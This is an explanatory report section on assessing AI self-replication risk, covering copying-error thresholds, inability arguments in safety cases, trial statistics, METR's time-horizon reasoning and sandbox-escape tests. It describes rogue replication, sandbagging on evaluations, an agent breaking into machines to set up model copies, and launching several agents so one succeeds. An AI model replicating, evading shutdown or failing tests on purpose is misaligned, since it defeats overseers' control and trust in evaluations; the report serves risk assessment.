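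Notes can change even more than settings, since each copy may rewrite them. These changes can help, as when inherited notes raised the success rate of Anthropic's small agents across generations. Personality is harder to transfer exactly. In *Persona self-replication experiment*, a chatbot persona directed its own transfer onto GPT-4o, with access to a more capable helper model and training services. A second transfer, onto Llama-70B, which is built differently, was somewhat less faithful. A persona that moved repeatedly between models could drift far from the original.

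### Eigen's error threshold

Biology has a well-known theory about copying errors. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately simple self-replicating molecules must copy themselves to preserve the information they carry. If a molecule has L units and each has a chance u of being miscopied, a whole copy is correct with probability (1 − u)^L. This is the p^n formula again, with units in place of steps. If the best version reproduces σ times as fast as the faulty ones, it persists only if

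σ(1 − u)^L > 1.

When the error rate per unit, u, is small, a molecule can have at most about ln(σ)/u units, where σ is how many times as fast it reproduces as its faulty versions. If it reproduces ten times as fast and the error rate is 1%, the limit is about 230 units. Beyond this error threshold, mutants crowd out the original version.

The threshold places no practical limit on copying weights. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B contain about 950 billion bits, so with σ at 10 the formula would allow only about one wrong bit in 400 billion. That accuracy would be hard to achieve when copying a molecule, because most errors go uncorrected, but a computer can achieve it easily by checking the file and sending it again if the check fails.

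Eigen's model fits notes and settings poorly. They have no fixed length, an agent changes them deliberately, and a later copy can repair a fault or restore a clean version, which the model leaves out. But reproduction still has to be fast enough to make up for defective copies, as in the model. Suppose a sound copy makes 1.65 copies on average (R), but 30% of them inherit a defect that stops them from replicating. Each sound copy then leaves an average of 1.16 sound successors, and the population can still grow. If half inherit such a defect, the average falls to 0.83 and the population dies out. With an R of 1.65, the share of sound copies has to stay above 61% for the population to grow.

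Compounding errors do not protect against replication if the defective copies can still replicate. Molecules whose copying error rate exceeds Eigen's threshold keep multiplying after they have lost the original information. Similarly, a population of agents could lose its original instructions or personality and keep spreading. This drift would also make the population harder to predict.

Some changes would also help copies spread. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on agents that copy their text files instead of weights, warns that evolution could make such a threat escalate quickly once it appeared. *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, by alexwasburne, applies to AI tools the ecological rule that when species compete for the same limited resource, the winner is the one that can still reproduce when the resource is scarcest. By this rule, competition for machines might favour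 frugal copies, which could mean those with a smaller model or a simpler setup that runs on cheaper machines. But a copy with too small a model would make more mistakes, so selection would favour frugality only as long as it did not lower R.

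## What a failed test lets a risk assessor conclude

AI companies have used failed replication tests as evidence that a model needs no safeguards against replication. They reason that a model cannot do harm by replicating if it cannot complete the chain of steps, even if it tries. This is called an inability argument. Developers use such arguments in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes inability arguments as developers' main grounds at the time for claiming that their systems could not cause a catastrophe.

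### The steps of an inability argument

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of the argument. Applied to replication, its premises are:

1. A red team, meaning people who look for ways a system could do harm, has identified the strategies an agent could use to replicate if nothing restricted it.
2. The red team has designed test tasks such that an agent that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
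3. The agent fails the tasks, even after extra training on them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will stay unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the model and its users are.

The conclusion is meant to hold even if anyone could download the model and remove its restrictions, so an assessor cannot rely on the agent lacking money or a cloud account. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* points out that a highly autonomous system might obtain these for itself, and obtaining them is one of the steps in replication.

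Failing a necessary step is strong evidence that an agent cannot complete the whole chain. An agent that gets past one necessary step in at most 3% of runs can complete the chain in at most 3% of runs, however good it is at everything else. But the test must allow as many tries at that step as the agent would get in practice, since ten independent tries at 3% succeed 26% of the time. The step must also have no substitute, since an agent that cannot transfer its weights, for example, may still be able to download them.

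Passing the tasks proves much less than failing them, because the tasks may omit a hard step. OpenAI described its replication tasks for the o1 model as "necessary substeps" that a highly autonomous model should manage before it becomes dangerous. By that reasoning, a model that fails is probably not yet dangerous in this way, but one that passes needs a harder test.

### GPT-4o's 100 trials

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is an early example of such a result. OpenAI gave the model access to a cloud account and asked it to install an open-weight language model that other programs could use. Another task involved simple software engineering for fraud. OpenAI also included easier versions, which offered hints or covered only part of a task. GPT-4o scored 0% across 100 trials, and OpenAI rated its autonomy as "Low".

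In most runs the model completed some substeps, such as logging in to a virtual machine, but it often spent a long time fixing simple mistakes by trial and error. Staff found that a few runs that passed the automatic grader had failed the underlying task. In one case the model had started a web server with the right interface but no language model behind it.

OpenAI's tasks were easier than replication, since GPT-4o did not have to pay for a server or obtain private weights. Its failure was therefore good evidence that it could not replicate with the harness used. It did not show that models of that generation were incapable of replication under other conditions. In the same year, two open-weight models made working copies of themselves in the Fudan tests, which used a different sequence of steps and a different harness.

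### What a run of failures rules out

Statisticians usually treat a success rate as incompatible with a result if it would produce that result less than 5% of the time. For 100 independent failures in a row, the highest compatible rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p is about 3%. For larger tests, this limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a success | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of succeeding within 100 attempts at that rate |
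|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

The 95% in the third row follows from the 5% convention. If an agent has a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Testers who run 100 trials can therefore rule out only agents that would be very likely to succeed within 100 attempts. An agent that failed every trial might well succeed if it gets more attempts in the world than it got in the test. METR gives an agent six trials on each task in its time-horizon tests, which is enough to rule out very little about any single task.

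These figures are upper limits, and an agent that failed 100 times may have no chance of succeeding. Records of the failed runs can help an assessor judge this. If every run stops at the same step, the agent probably lacks a skill that the step requires, whereas failures scattered over many steps make it more plausible that a run could occasionally succeed by chance. OpenAI reported one figure for all its replication tasks, so if the 100 trials were spread across several tasks, the limit for any single task is higher than 3%.

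Ruling out a growing population of agents takes more trials than ruling out a reliable agent. A copy that lasted ten days and made one attempt an hour would need a success rate of only 0.42% to replace itself. To exclude that rate with 95% confidence, an assessor would need about 720 trials without a success. Measuring the stages separately can save effort, provided each later stage starts from a machine in the state an agent left it. An agent with a 20% chance of passing each of four stages completes all four in 0.16% of runs. An assessor would need about 1,900 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing one success, but 100 runs of each stage would give a reasonable estimate of all four rates.

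### METR's argument from time horizons

In its 2025 reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assessed whether the models could handle long tasks well enough in general, rather than simulating replication. In the GPT-5 report, it concluded that small further improvements to that model were unlikely to enable "rogue replication", METR's term for agents acquiring resources and evading shutdown.

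In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. It then extrapolated from the growth of earlier horizons to estimate how far OpenAI's models might improve in six months. METR took a value near the top of the plausible range and assumed OpenAI might have had equally capable models internally 60 days before release. This gave a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours.

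METR judged that even a 50% time horizon of 20 hours would be too short for a model to pose a catastrophic risk through replication. An agent at that level would fail more than half of the tasks that take a skilled engineer longer than 20 hours, such as setting up a language-model service that survives hardware failures. The tasks it could complete 80% of the time would be only about a quarter as long. A replicating agent would also need to carry out much more complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators were looking for it. METR had seen agents solve hour-long programming tasks but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

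METR did not name a time horizon at which replication would become feasible. It considered 20 hours too low, so a model with a longer horizon may still be unable to replicate.

This method covers models that do not exist yet, and it does not require anyone to list and simulate every step of the chain. But a general horizon is a poor guide to performance on one particular task. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, broke into a machine and set up a working copy of another model in 81% of Palisade's runs. METR's conclusion can still be right, because the Palisade agents did not have to pay for machines or defend them, but a model with a horizon well below 20 hours could evidently complete much of the chain.

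METR also had little direct evidence about tasks of that length. It ran two such tasks: a program that recommends when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each, counting those by an early version of the model. Five failures in five attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%.

### Where models stand against 20 hours

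The best models now have time horizons above 20 hours on software tasks that a computer can check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available in November 2026, and reports of METR's latest results put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. METR's 2025 argument depended on the leading models' horizons staying below 20 hours, so it no longer applies to them.

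Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* reports that METR's chart had reached 16 hours by May 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This does not disprove METR's worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes, which covered only OpenAI's models. But METR's task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it could not have shown that a stronger model was still below 20 hours.

Critics think results measured at 50% success make models look more capable than they are. Marcus calls 50% a low bar and notes the lack of data at 95% or 99%. For replication, this objection matters mainly where an agent cannot recover from a failure.

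Naam compares the horizons with records of real work inside two AI companies. After an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 to 41 times as long. An assessor who divided today's horizons by 40 and compared the result with 20 hours would count part of this gap twice, because METR had already allowed for agents doing worse outside its tests. Some further discount may still be justified, because Naam finds that the gap is growing.

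Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involve writing code for its model-serving software. A replicating agent also has to serve a model, though it can use free software that is much simpler than OpenAI's internal systems. Success rates for each kind of work in the chain would be more useful to an assessor than one overall time horizon.

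The time horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That could raise METR's worst case to about 31 hours, although the 20-hour tasks it was compared with might be mislabelled in the same way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A projection based partly on the easier stretch would tend to overstate later growth, which is the safer error for a worst-case estimate.

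### Why negative results expire or mislead

A failed test result applies to a model together with its harness, and a better harness can change the result even if the model stays the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. It scored 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results also depended on the harness, with an estimated time horizon below an hour in OpenAI's own Codex harness. An assessor who had used only that harness would have reported about a third of the time horizon the model could reach.

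A larger token budget helps some agents but not others. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the result. Using several different agents might have helped more. METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. This came to about 10 hours, or more than 15 without the tasks METR suspected of being faulty. METR warns that this calculation selects the luckiest agent after the fact. But someone trying to get an agent to replicate could also benefit from luck by launching several different agents, since only one has to succeed.

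Faulty tests can also make an able agent fail. When METR excluded seven problematic tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. When METR also counted cheating as success, the horizon rose to 5 hours 15 minutes. The original estimate was far enough below 20 hours that neither change altered METR's conclusion.

Models that recognise a test could fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell when it was taking one of METR's tests, but found no sign of sandbagging in 81 records of the model's reasoning. By the same calculation as for failed trials, finding no cases in 81 records is compatible with sandbagging in up to about 4% of runs, even if the reviewers would have noticed every case. METR also argued that the model was too unreliable to deceive testers in a sophisticated way. This argument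 is partly circular, because the evidence of unreliability came from tests that sandbagging could have affected. The better evidence against sandbagging is that the result matched the trend in earlier models and OpenAI's own expectations.

Every negative result holds only for a limited time, because agents keep improving. From March to October 2026, the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 13% to 35%. Palisade's success rate with Claude models rose even faster. METR limited its conclusion to six months and assumed no sudden breakthroughs. A developer can retest a closed model when a better harness appears, and withdraw it if necessary. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can keep improving the harness or training the model further, so the original result would have to hold indefinitely.

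### Why positive results can overstate the danger

A success proves that the agent can complete the tested chain under the tested conditions, even if it fails other tests. But those conditions often make the task easier. When the test machines are left open or have planted weaknesses, the success rate applies only to machines the agent can enter. To estimate the rate on the open internet, an assessor would also need to know how often an agent finds such a machine.

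Tests without defenders measure how often an attempt succeeds, but not how often an attempt permanently prevents the agent from trying again. The reproduction number depends on both, so a high success rate alone does not show that a population of agents would grow.

General tests are lenient in similar ways. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. None of the tasks involves other agents, few require using a limited resource carefully, and very few punish mistakes. A reckless agent can therefore score as well as a careful one, though outside the test it would be more likely to empty its account or expose itself. Automatic grading can also add false successes, as it did with GPT-4o.

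### How developers treat replication now

In its 2024 scorecard, OpenAI counted replication as part of model autonomy, one of the risks it rated. Since then, both OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped treating the ability to replicate as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A replication test therefore matters less to a release decision than it did for GPT-4o, whether the model fails or passes.

Developers still test abilities and behaviour that bear on replication. Anthropic's Siren, which Zvi describes in *AI #196*, tests whether agents can or will try to escape from any of 26 sandboxes (isolated test environments) when tempted. An agent that stays inside might be unable to leave or might not be inclined to, and only being unable to leave would support an inability argument.

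Cybersecurity ratings also cover part of the chain. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level, which means it can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself. OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was unable to break in, so it has restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. The objection that replication tests use planted weaknesses is therefore less reassuring for Astra than for the models Palisade tested.
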